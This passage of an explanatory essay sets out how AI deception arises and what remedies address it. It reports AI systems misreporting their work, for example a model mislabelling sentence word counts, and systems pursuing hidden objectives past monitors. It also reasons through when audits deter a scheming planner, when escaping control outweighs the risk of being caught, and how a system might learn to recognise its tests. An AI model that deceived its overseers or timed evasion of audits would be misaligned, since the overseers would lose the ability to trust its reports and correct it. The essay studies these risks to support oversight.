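| Habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the second system also kept its faults to hard-to-check work, the firm would have to make both changes.

An audit that finds nothing is therefore ambiguous. If customers later discover the 50 faults, the firm can all but rule out blind error, because 100 random audits would miss all 50 scattered faults less than once in 200 tries. But the firm would still have to change the audit to tell whether the cause was the plan or the habit.

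The planner may be the easiest of the three to control. Suppose it gains 1 point if it hides a fault undetected and loses 8 if an audit catches it, and it can't tell which jobs the firm will audit. If the firm audits 10% of jobs, hiding a fault earns (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 8) = +0.1 points on average. If the firm audits 20%, it earns (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 8) = −0.8, so the planner stops. The other two systems don't weigh the odds, so they carry on as before. Apollo Research describes an extreme case, a deceptively aligned AI that always behaves well because its developers would certainly catch it if it didn't. Such an AI may be safe in practice, although Apollo warns that the arrangement could be fragile.

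Deterrence fails when a single deception is valuable enough. If hiding one fault let the planner escape the firm's control, and escaping was worth 1,000 points, the attempt would gain about 798 points on average, even with a 20% audit rate. A blind error or a habit could also cause a disaster, but it would not be timed for when deception gained the planner the most points.

### Which remedies work for which cause?

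Better grading helps the people or programs that score a model's work detect its faults. It should help most with trained habits, and rewarding correctness instead of approval did help in Wen and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the opposite experiment, in which researchers deliberately used a weak grader that the model could fool. The weak grader rated the model's answers as more and more accurate, while a stronger grader found that they were getting worse. This is good evidence that a weak grader can do harm, but it doesn't measure how much a better one would help in practice.

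Developers can't count on better grading to remove a system's plan to deceive them. In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes systems that seek influence. They would score well in training because good scores bring influence, and if developers favour systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain more influence. A better grader would leave such a system fewer chances to cheat, but the system's high scores wouldn't show why it was behaving well.

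It also helps to keep some graders separate from the work. Greenblatt noticed that when a group of agents used regular reviews to decide what to do next, other reviewers became somewhat worse at judging the project. He suspects that work shaped to satisfy one reviewer can also look better to other reviewers than it is.

Honesty training tries to change what a model tells people about its work. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to make occasional mistakes on factual questions and then admit them when asked, so that it would learn to admit mistakes it hadn't been trained to make. They then gave it tasks in which it had to complete a hidden objective alongside the user's without a monitor catching it. When asked about its objectives, it tended to confess the details despite pressure to conceal them.

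This is encouraging because the model learned to admit factual mistakes and then also revealed secrets. But the researchers had given it those secrets, and a model that had acquired its own goal and expected to lose it by confessing would have a stronger reason to lie. The method also works only if someone asks the model.

In OpenAI's confession method, after the model has answered, a system message tells it to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any doubts. A separate grader rewards this confession only for honesty. The score never affects the reward for the original answer, so the model loses no reward in training by admitting that it cheated.

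In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact, but it still labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)". The first sentence was labelled "(12)" but had 11 words. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement. The labels resemble the database agent's checkmarks, and a similar confession would have alerted the reviewer to the missing merge.

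OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks meant to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how honest it was afterwards. It would be the same if the model broke its instructions 44% of the time and confessed in nine cases out of ten, or broke them 8.8% of the time and confessed in half.

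The weak-grader experiment gives a better reason for optimism. The same kind of grader scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate as the answers got worse. By the end, the model confessed to nearly all its failures. According to OpenAI, this is because it is usually easier for a model to give a true account with evidence than to invent a false one that will convince the grader.

Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Confessions therefore seem to work best for trained habits, especially when the model can already say what it left out, as Greenblatt's agents usually could.

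The promise that confessing won't be penalised is less convincing to a model with a long-term plan. The promise covers only that round of training, and developers who read the confession will presumably try to change the model. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

Developers can also protect readers of a model's output without changing the model. Tarsney proposes "defensive systems", AI systems that detect misleading statements and add the missing context. In principle, these could help regardless of why a statement is misleading. Tarsney thinks they would have a natural advantage over a deceiver because it has to keep each new lie consistent with the old ones, but accepts that a dangerous system might need to succeed only once or twice.

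For AI agents with goals of their own, Tarsney suggests further precautions. Developers could conceal the defensive system from the agent and limit what it knows about the people it deals with. They could also put the agent through thousands of simulated situations and reset its memory after each one. These measures are mainly useful against a system that might plan around its tests, and would do little about blind errors. The usefulness of even Tarsney's safeguards therefore depends partly on what the system is trying to do.

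| Remedy | Honest error | Trained habit | Plan to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better grading | Helps if graders can see the error | Removes the reward for misleading them | May only teach the system to satisfy the new grader |
| Training to admit mistakes | Helps only once the system notices the error | Helps if someone asks | Worked on secrets that researchers had supplied |
| Confessions | Miss errors that the system doesn't notice | Probably the best fit | Less reliable if confessing would ruin the plan |
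| Audits the system can't predict | No better than ordinary audits | No better than ordinary audits | Can catch or deter it |
| Defensive systems | Can correct the mistake | Can point out what is missing | Need protection from the system they monitor |

Developers will often have to choose a response without knowing whether the deception was intended. If they mistake a habit for a deliberate plan, they mostly waste money on secrecy. The opposite mistake is worse because they may retrain the system until the misleading reports disappear from its tests and conclude that they have fixed it, when it has only learned to recognise the tests. Apollo therefore recommends studying how a system developed, including its training data and earlier versions, as well as testing the finished model.
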